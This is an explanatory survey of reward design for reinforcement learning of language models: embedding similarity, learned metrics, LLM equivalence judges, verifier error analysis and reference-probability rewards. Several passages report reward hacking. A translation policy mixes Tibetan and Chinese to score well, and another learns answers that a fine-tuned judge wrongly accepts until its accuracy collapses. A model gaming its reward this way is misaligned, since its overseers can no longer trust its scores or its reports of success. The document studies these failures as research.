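| 0.8 to 1 (nearly or fully equivalent) | about 23% |

If the first sentence were the reference, a cosine reward would score a direct contradiction above a near-perfect paraphrase almost a quarter of the time, and above a looser paraphrase close to half the time.

The likely reason is that search is a major use of embeddings. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) observes that many search systems only need to find relevant content, regardless of finer differences in meaning. Someone searching for polar bears and obesity would want to find both a claim about them and its denial.

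Numbers cause similar trouble. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, here 20% and 5%. Across thirteen embedding models, the right answer's vector was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%, and accuracy on four-digit numbers was no better than chance. This test is harder than matching a reference, because the model has to work out that 20 is more than 15, whereas a reference could contain "20%" itself. Still, the result suggests that numbers have little influence on the vector's direction.

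Comparing word by word doesn't fully solve the problem, because opposites and neighboring numbers appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations still averaged 0.85 on BERTScore after one word was changed to reverse the sentiment. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example, found by searching for changes that would fool the metric, in which replacing "seven" with "eight" raised a sentence's BERTScore by 0.28%.

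There is less evidence on names. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 metrics on translations into which 35 kinds of error had been introduced, including replacing one name with another. Metrics based on neural networks detected the errors far better than those that count shared words. But one neural metric, COMET-QE, was more sensitive to a repeated word than to a wrong name. It works without a reference, so it had no correct English name to compare with. Shared names can also hide other errors. The embedding model described in *Focus On Facts* (2026) was trained specifically to detect changed facts, but it could still give two texts a high similarity because they mentioned the same names, even if one of them got the relation between the names wrong.

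Extra training can reduce these weaknesses. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that training two metrics on negated sentences made them much more sensitive to negation, but they still could not detect swapped words.

### Small differences within a group

Embedding scores usually occupy a narrow range. Some of the models Cao tested gave even unrelated sentences a similarity above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the average score $b$ of random sentence pairs and replace each score $s$ with $(s-b)/(1-b)$. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order.

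Because GRPO standardizes the scores in each group, such rescaling has no effect if similarity is the only reward. The narrow range does matter when a second reward is added. Suppose four answers have similarities of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all but the last also earn one point for correct formatting, the advantages become +0.62, +0.58, +0.53 and −1.73. The third answer is now encouraged instead of discouraged, and the gap between it and the best answer has shrunk from 1.79 to 0.09, so the training signal from this group is almost entirely about formatting rather than meaning.

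Some researchers transform the score so that differences between high scores count for more. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), which trains a small model to match a stronger model's answers, does this by raising the score to a power. But when the wrong answer scores highest, a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can't help.

That becomes more likely with long answers, because a single vector has to represent everything in them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The answers in a GRPO group usually share a topic, so a wrong date or a missing "not" may change the cosine less than a harmless difference in style.

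### Training on the similarity of X-ray reports

One remedy for long texts is to embed each sentence separately. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, did this to train models that write reports on chest X-rays. The order of the findings in such a report carries no medical meaning, so their reward ignores it. For sentences $i$ and $j$ from the two reports, the distance is $d_{ij} = (1 - \cos(v_i, v_j))/2$. With $n$ sentences in the sampled report and $m$ in the reference, the first version of the reward is

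$$r = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j d_{ij} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i d_{ij}\right).$$

This is close to BERTScore but compares sentences instead of words. The second version replaces the averages with the distance of the worst-matched sentence in either report, so one missing or invented finding can determine the whole score.

They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on reports, then trained them with GRPO. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR, one of two datasets, averaged over the three models. RadGraph F1 measures agreement on clinical terms and the relations between them, and CheXbert F1 measures agreement on which medical conditions are present.

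| Training | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| SFT, then GRPO on format alone | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| SFT, then GRPO on exact match | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| SFT, then GRPO on average distance | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
| SFT, then GRPO on worst distance | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

The rise in BERTScore is weak evidence of better reports, since the reward measures nearly the same thing. The clinical scores are more informative, but improved by about 0.02 at most. On the other dataset, ReXGradient, average distance did better than worst distance and raised all three scores on average. But for the smallest model, BERTScore rose from 0.339 to 0.367 while RadGraph F1 fell from 0.247 to 0.224. The model's CheXbert F1 rose, so its reports didn't clearly get worse, and RadGraph is a rough measure. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards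 via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) found that RadGraph separated CT reports poorly and gave the smallest gains of the rewards compared.

Negation is a particular concern here because radiologists routinely list what they did not find. Gulluk and colleagues suggest that the worst-distance reward penalizes contradictory observations. It can do so only if the encoder places "There is a pleural effusion" far from "There is no pleural effusion", and Cao's results give little reason to expect that.

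Policies can also exploit embedding rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their encoder gave Tibetan and Chinese texts with the same meaning similar vectors, so the policy could mix the two languages and still score well, and it often did. They had to add a second reward that checked the script. With that check, GPT-5.2 chose the model's headlines over those of a model trained with SFT on the same data, by 51.2% to 35.1%, but chose the SFT model's translations, by 59.2% to 33.5%. One plausible explanation is that an article has many good headlines, so copying the reference's wording helps less with headlines than with translation.

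### PrefBERT, a scorer trained on ratings

Ordinary embedding training doesn't teach a network which differences make an answer worse. A learned metric starts from the same kind of network but is trained to predict quality ratings. The best-known examples, BLEURT and COMET, were both built for machine translation. Many learned metrics also process the two texts together, so a "not" in one can affect how the network represents the other. However, learned metrics need ratings to train on and may fail on texts unlike their training data.

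Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built such a metric specifically as a reward for long answers. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and learned from about 19,000 examples, each with a reference, another answer and a rating $s$ from 1 to 5. The examples came from two existing collections, one mostly of long answers rated on qualities such as emotional intelligence, the other of answers rated for correctness. The network receives the reference and the answer as one string, without the question, and outputs a number $\hat r$ between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average of

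$$\left(\hat r - \frac{s-1}{4}\right)^2.$$

The researchers compared PrefBERT with three other rewards. ROUGE-L and BERTScore also use the reference, but GRM-LLaMA-3B does not. It is a general reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons between answers, and it has about 20 times as many parameters as PrefBERT. The researchers trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for one pass over 29,536 prompts, sampling four answers per prompt. The prompts came from ELI5 (questions and answers from Reddit), Alpaca (instructions answered by an older OpenAI model) and LongForm (human-written documents with instructions generated to fit them).

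GPT-4 was then given the reference for each of 3,346 test prompts and rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating and, in brackets, the share of answers rated 4 or 5.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 (38.9%) | 3.59 (53.2%) |
| SFT, three passes | 2.57 (14.6%) | 2.59 (14.1%) |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 2.62 (8.8%) | 3.37 (40.7%) |
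| GRPO, BERTScore | 2.47 (6.5%) | 3.49 (47.9%) |
| GRPO, general reward model | 3.79 (65.7%) | 3.99 (71.6%) |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.74 (65.4%) | 3.98 (70.7%) |

PrefBERT matched the much larger reward model, and both models trained with it beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct before this training, which averaged 3.69. Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse, and BERTScore beat ROUGE-L only on the larger one. Li and colleagues suspect the two metrics gave too weak a signal, because average rewards rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore during training. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, and poor ranking within the groups is at least as likely. The starting model may matter too. Chang and colleagues got large gains from BLEU on Qwen models without official instruction training, while the models here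 could already follow instructions and had less to gain from a crude reward.

Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 test prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| 3B model trained with | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| SFT | 1.93 | 13.4% | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
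| General reward model | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |

The general reward model dropped from first place to second-last. The policy trained with it had learned to write very long answers, which GPT-4 rated highly and people disliked. PrefBERT came first among the 3B models, but its average was only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's. The size of this lead is uncertain because PrefBERT's overall figures include an average of 3.36, which is impossible when its averages on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5.

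Some of PrefBERT's advantage came from presentation. About 81% of the PrefBERT-trained model's answers contained headings, lists or similar formatting, compared with 29% for the starting model, and raters often commented on their readability. Accuracy is harder to judge from these ratings. In one test, models had to say in three sentences who Jagadeesh Kanna was. The reference, written by a larger Qwen model, described an Indian film actor, as did the untrained 3B model, but the PrefBERT-trained model described the founder of an online furniture company. Li and colleagues present this last answer as an improvement for its depth and adherence to the instructions, although it contradicts the reference about who the man is.

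## Asking a model whether two answers agree

BLEU, BERTScore and PrefBERT all score an answer without access to the question. An equivalence judge is a language model that receives the question along with the two answers. It can use general knowledge to recognize "4.9 N·m" and "4.9 J" as the same amount of work. However, it is sometimes wrong, and the effect on training depends on which answers it misjudges.

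### From question to verdict

Su and colleagues use one of the simplest versions. Their prompt contains the question, the reference and only the last line of the sampled answer. The judge must reply yes if the final result matches the reference and no if it doesn't, without any explanation. An unclear or incomplete answer counts as a no.

The reward can be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Su and colleagues also tried a softer version, which uses the probability the judge gave to its reply. After a yes, the reward is the probability of yes, and after a no, it is 1 minus the probability of no. For example, a yes with probability 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 instead of 1.

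In Ma and colleagues' method, a program first extracts a short final answer, for example from a box. If it finds none, the reward is −0.5. Otherwise, a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters reasons in writing about whether the extracted answer matches the reference, then concludes with true or false. A match earns 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 that grows with the difference in length between the answer and the reference.

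Extraction can fail when a long answer contains several intermediate results. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained judges to read the whole output, find the final answer, compare it with the reference and give a one-step verdict. In the paper's tests, written reasoning made little difference to a large judge's accuracy. When GPT-4o reasoned before each verdict, its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0% on one test set and fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on another. The cost of grading the first set rose from $13.09 to $20.15.

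### Large general judges and small trained ones

Any capable language model can act as a judge with a suitable prompt, but a larger judge can train a better policy. Su and colleagues' policy reached 58.8% on school mathematics with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, and 62.7% with a 72-billion-parameter one. A large judge takes a lot of compute, though, because a training run like DeepSeek-R1's needs 512 verdicts at every step.

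Su and colleagues therefore trained a small judge to copy the large one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with four sampled answers each, and kept all 160,000 verdicts of the 72-billion-parameter judge. The answers varied in quality and format because the policy was changing as it trained. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the verdicts. A policy trained with this small judge reached 62.5%, almost the same as one trained with the large judge. No person checked the verdicts, so the small judge presumably learned the large one's mistakes too.

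Chen and colleagues took more care with their labels. GPT-4o labeled every training example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and any example whose two labels differed. People also checked every example in both test sets. The table compares some of the resulting judges with GPT-4o, with the rule-based program Math-Verify, and with JudgeLM, an older model trained to score the general quality of answers.

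| Checker | Accuracy, main test set | Accuracy, unfamiliar question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| xVerify, 7B | 97.5% | 96.4% |

A judge with half a billion parameters nearly matched GPT-4o because it had only one narrow task to learn. The comparison is unfair to Math-Verify, since the test sets include multiple-choice and classification questions that it was not designed for. Math-Verify's accuracy was 86.7% on the mathematics questions in the main test set.

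The trained judges did worse on a benchmark from other researchers. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. A reasoning model answered them in 4,553 tokens on average, and experts labeled each answer as right or wrong. The judges received the complete answers and had to give a verdict within eight tokens, which ruled out judges that reason first.

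| Judge | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Correct mathematics answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5B | 88.8% | 88.7% | 64.9% |
| xVerify, 9B | 91.0% | 84.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 83.5% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors come from rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. The larger xVerify judge had the highest accuracy but rejected almost half of the correct answers in mathematics. The ordinary Qwen model accepted nearly all of them, but it also accepted many more wrong answers than xVerify did.

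### What counts as agreement

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, define two answers as equivalent if they represent the same mathematical object, however they are written. Their Principia dataset asks for equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions, all of which can be written correctly in many ways. They collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model gave opposite verdicts, and human labels showed that o3 was right on 94.05% of them. This is strong evidence against using Math-Verify's rules for such answers, but the sample excludes any answers that both checkers misjudged.

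Outside mathematics, defining agreement requires more decisions. The experts who labeled VerifyBench accepted "sodium chloride" for "NaCl", and common or Latin names for a species as long as they were biologically accurate. They marked an answer wrong if it derived the correct result but stated a different one at the end. Another group could reasonably have decided some of these cases differently.

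Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that agreement often depends on unwritten criteria. For example, 1 + 3.14 is a wrong answer to an exact calculation whose reference is 1 + π, but it may be fine in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value. A judge that receives only the question and the reference has to guess which standard applies.

Their method tries to learn such standards from a judge's repeated mistakes. It runs the judge on 5,000 labeled examples, groups the errors that recur, and writes a rule for each group, with examples and counterexamples. If code can apply a rule, the method turns it into a small program that returns "correct", "incorrect" or no decision, and keeps the program only if it causes no new errors on the 5,000 examples. Rules that need judgment go into the judge's prompt. When a new answer arrives, the programs run first, and the judge handles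 whatever they leave undecided.

With GPT-5.4-Mini as the judge, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 91.0% to 93.1%. (One of the four is also called VerifyBench but is a different collection.) The improved prompt alone reached only 91.3%, so most of the gain came from the programs, which also reduced calls to the judge by 32%. The method learns the human labelers' conventions and makes them explicit, but it doesn't show that they are right.

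When answers are whole explanations, "agree" could mean at least three things: that both answers reach the same conclusion, that the sampled answer includes the reference's key points, or that nothing in it contradicts the reference. The table applies these definitions to the four answers about ice from the GRPO example. The reference's key points are that water expands as it freezes and that ice is therefore less dense.

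| Sampled answer | Same conclusion | Same key points | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water shrinks as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it. | Yes | No | No |
| Water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ice is less dense than water. | Yes | No | Yes |
| In ice the molecules lock into an open lattice, so the same weight takes up more room. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

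A judge that compares only conclusions would accept the false explanation. One that looks only for contradictions would give full reward to an answer that makes no claims. Requiring the key points is stricter, but an answer could include both and add a false claim that the reference doesn't mention. A sensible definition of agreement for explanations would probably require the key points and forbid contradictions, but the judge would still need its own knowledge to catch false additions.

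A common approach is to turn the reference into a checklist and have a judge decide each item separately, which gives the answer a grade instead of a yes or no. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on checklists written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while policies trained on checklists written without one scored 32.0. Judges still make mistakes on single items. Compared with a panel of stronger models, a weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical items and 19.8% of science items, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4%, respectively.

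Most evidence on equivalence judges comes from questions with a definite final result. Even in Su and colleagues' school mathematics data, where references average dozens of words, the judge receives only the last line of the sampled answer.

### Training with a judge instead of a rule

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each of their two datasets. The table shows accuracy with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO.

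| Reward | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| None (SFT on the references) | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Share of words in common | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| Rule: the reference appears in the answer | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| 72B judge, probability | 62.3 | 30.3 |
| Trained 7B judge, yes or no | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| Trained 7B judge, probability | 62.2 | 31.2 |

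Both judges did better than the rule, which did much better than word overlap. On the college subjects, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts added about four points, perhaps because matching those answers is harder and a confident verdict is more often mistaken. That advantage didn't hold with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, where the probability version did slightly worse.

The gap between the rule and the judge grew with more training data. In a separate experiment on the college subjects, increasing the number of questions from 20,000 to 100,000 raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained judge but lowered it from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

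These results probably overstate the advantage of judges. The rule was crude, accepting only answers that contained the text of the reference. Also, the 72-billion-parameter judge that graded the final tests had either supplied the training rewards or been used to train the small judge that supplied them. A policy that had learned to produce answers this judge wrongly accepts would therefore have scored well on the tests.

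Ma and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem because three of their four measures of success are multiple-choice tests. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, their trained judge accepted 78.7%, and a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. The rule-based checker rejected "4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t", for example, because the reference had "x =", "y =" and "z =" before the three expressions. The sample included no answers that Gemini considered wrong, so it couldn't be used to measure how often either method accepts wrong answers.

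They then trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each checker.

| Test | Rules | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tests | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 60.1 |

The policy trained with the judge scored higher on every test than the one trained with rules, but by two points at most, even though the judge had accepted more than three times as many of the answers Gemini marked correct as the rules had. The difference might have grown with more training. On MMLU-Pro, the policy trained with rules stopped improving around step 60, while the policy trained with the judge was still improving at step 120.

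A strong judge seems to matter more when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues trained four models on their 248,000 Principia questions and found Math-Verify unreliable on such answers. They got the best results with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, as the judge. Training raised the models' scores on the Principia benchmark by 7.22% to 18.35%. Some of that gain could reflect mistakes by o3, the model that graded the benchmark, but scores on the 2024 AIME competition, where the answers are plain numbers, also rose by 7.5% to 17.5%.

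Turning every question into multiple choice would remove the need for a judge, but Aggarwal and colleagues found that models work backward from the options. When they removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, the score of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 69.3 to 55.6. They also got better training results when they left out multiple-choice questions.

### How wrong verdicts weaken the learning signal

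A simple model of errors shows how much a faulty checker costs. Suppose its false positive rate is $a$ and its false negative rate is $b$. With rewards of 0 and 1, correct answers then earn $1 - b$ on average and wrong answers earn $a$. The difference between them is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that accepts every answer with the same probability has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers receive a higher average reward than correct ones.

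Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 \approx 0.90$. A model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 \approx 0.50$. The judge therefore separates correct from wrong answers about half as well as a perfect checker.

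GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers in a large group:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the checker accepts. If a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, then $q = (1-b)(1-p) + ap$. The next table applies these formulas to the two MATH-500 checkers.

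| Wrong answers in the group | Advantage gap, perfect checker | Advantage gap, rules | Advantage gap, model judge | Answers accepted by the judge that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 | 4% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 | 29% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 78% |

The judge does worst on hard questions. When 90% of the answers are wrong, 78% of the answers the judge accepts are also wrong, so the few correct ones stand out less than they should. The rules still give a gap of 3.14 between correct and wrong answers in this case, because every answer they accept is correct.

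Rad and colleagues conclude that the sign of $J$ determines the outcome of training. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Errors that leave $J$ positive only slow learning. They tested this on Python programming tasks by flipping rewards at random, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

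The claim that errors only slow learning has less support in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) reports training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with artificial errors in the rewards. Sampling many more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap the errors caused. False positives may also do more harm than $J$ implies. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Rad and colleagues set $J$ to 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

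The two MATH-500 checkers also aren't representative of rules and judges in general. Gupta and Joshi report that rule checkers accept between 86% and 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. If they accept almost no wrong answers, these percentages are also their values of $J$, so in general science the rules may be no better than the judge with $J = 0.50$. Configuration also matters, since four setups of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. According to *TinyV* (2025), the most common causes of wrong rejections are differences in language, format and notation.

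Some judges do better than the one on MATH-500. About 45% of the answers in VerifyBench are correct, so the accuracies given earlier imply that the 9-billion-parameter xVerify judge accepted about 4% of wrong answers and the prompted Qwen model about 25%. Their $J$ values were therefore about 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide

xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but according to Gupta and Joshi, using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. There are several likely reasons. Much of xVerify's lead came from question types that Math-Verify wasn't built for, and its lead on mathematics was smaller. Math-Verify's errors are also mostly rejections, which weaken the signal but seldom reward a wrong answer. And a fixed test counts every verdict equally, while GRPO learns nothing from a group in which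 all the answers get the same reward.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the more accurate of two judges was worse for training. They applied rules first and asked a judge only about the answers that the rules had rejected. One judge was an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was the same model fine-tuned for the task. For the answers that the rules had rejected, the table gives each judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the judge accepted). The last column is the policy's best average on six mathematics benchmarks.

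| Checker | Precision | Recall | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the ordinary judge | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning improved both measures but removed most of the gain from having a judge. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply, while a separate check by GPT-4o showed that fewer answers were correct. The policy's accuracy then collapsed. Some judges approve answers with no content, and a policy can learn to produce such answers during training.

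The formula for $J$ can't predict such a collapse because it assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of most wrong ones, but always accepts one rare kind of wrong answer. If that kind makes up one in a thousand wrong answers, a fixed test would give $a \approx 0.02$ and $J \approx 0.93$, which looks excellent. But the rare kind earns an average reward of 1, while correct answers earn 0.95. Once the policy produces the rare kind often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, the policy shifts toward it. Then $a$ rises, even though the judge hasn't changed, because the answers it receives are no longer like those in the test.

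Whether this happens also depends on the policy. The ordinary judge had similar weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it directly, but the policy did not exploit them. They suspect the policy was too weak to find them, in which case a stronger one might. A 3-billion-parameter xVerify judge, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, resisted their attacks much better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. So a judge can be both accurate and robust, but the two have to be tested separately.

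Accuracy on a fixed test can still help identify judges that are too weak to use in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The test is much less useful for choosing between two judges that both score well.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze when the reward can rise while correctness falls. They show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without also losing correct ones. They propose auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to adjust the training, which reduced accepted errors and raised correctness in their experiments.

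Huang and colleagues ran an audit of this kind with GPT-4o, though they used it only to monitor training. At each checkpoint they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the policy's new answers. In an earlier test, GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with people's (Cohen's kappa 0.93). However, a second model can't catch mistakes it shares with the judge, and adding more models may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made so many of the same errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

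## Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another kind of reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. A program puts the reference where the policy's own answer would have gone, and the policy's probability for that text is the reward. No judge has to decide whether two texts agree, because the sampled answer isn't compared with anything. For example, the reference "1648" gets a high probability if the reasoning dates a treaty to 1648 and a low one if it arrives at 1658. Scoring takes little compute, since the model can calculate the probability of every token in the reference in one pass without generating any text.

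### From exact match to probability

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* introduces a method of this kind, VeriFree, and shows that on average its reward equals a reward for exact matches. Let $z$ be the policy's reasoning about question $x$, and write $\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}$ for the exact-match reward, which is 1 if the sampled answer $y$ is identical to the reference $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. If the policy keeps the same reasoning and samples its answer again and again, the average reward is

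$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, but all its terms are zero except the one for the reference, so it equals the probability of the reference given the reasoning. Averaging over all the reasoning the policy might write then shows that the two rewards have the same expected value.

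The probability is less noisy than an exact-match reward, however. Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.3 after some reasoning. An exact-match reward would be 1 for about 30% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.3. The paper proves that VeriFree's gradient estimate never has higher variance than the exact-match one.

The identity holds only if exactly one string counts as correct. If the reference is "8/5", then "1.6" must count as wrong. The policy must also sample its answers from the same probabilities that the reward uses, so the equality fails if the policy always picks the most likely token. Finally, the identity is about average rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn the two rewards into different updates. VeriFree instead subtracts the average reward of the other samples in the group and doesn't divide.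 (Because the reward depends on the policy's own parameters, the update also raises the probability of the reference directly, in proportion to the reward.)

The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, keeping only those with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with Ma and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that can be graded without a judge.

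| Model | Before training | Trained with the judge | Trained with VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

On SuperGPQA, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. So for short answers, the policy's own probabilities worked about as well as a separate judge. To test how much assuming a single correct answer hurts performance, the researchers added equivalent correct answers to a set of mathematics questions. This improved the results only slightly, but short mathematical answers have few common forms.

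### Why long references are a problem

Suppose the reference is "The water expands slightly", each word is one token, and the model gives the words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 after some reasoning. The probability of the whole reference is their product, 0.073, while their mean is 0.70. The one unlikely word cuts the product to a tenth of what the other three would give.

Length makes this much worse. If each of a hundred tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. For mathematical proofs, the typical probability per token is closer to a third, which gives a hundred-token proof a probability of about $10^{-48}$. Rewards this small produce almost no update. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could in principle enlarge them, but the version Gupta and Joshi give adds a small constant to the denominator, and a reward of $10^{-48}$ would be negligible compared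 with that constant.

One response is to combine the token probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_T$ differently. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main options. The table applies four of them to the example and to two possible improvements. In the first, better reasoning doubles the probability of "expands" to 0.2. In the second, "expands" stays at 0.1 and the three easy words rise to 0.95.

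| Reward | Original | "Expands" at 0.2 | Easy words at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $\prod c_i$ | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.086 |
| Logarithm of the product, $\sum \log c_i$ | −2.62 | −1.93 | −2.46 |
| Geometric mean, $(\prod c_i)^{1/T}$ | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Mean, $\frac{1}{T}\sum c_i$ | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.738 |

The first three rewards are higher for the reasoning that made the important word more likely, while the mean is higher for the reasoning that made "the", "water" and "slightly" a little more likely.

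### RLPR

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) nevertheless chose the mean in *RLPR*, arguing that the product is too sensitive to harmless variation such as synonyms. If the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product rises fivefold while the mean goes only from 0.54 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues regard the same sensitivity as an advantage of the geometric mean, because the reasoning must then help predict every token. Both arguments are sound, but for different words. A low probability for "expands" shows that the reasoning missed the point, but "slightly" may be improbable only because the policy would have written "a bit".

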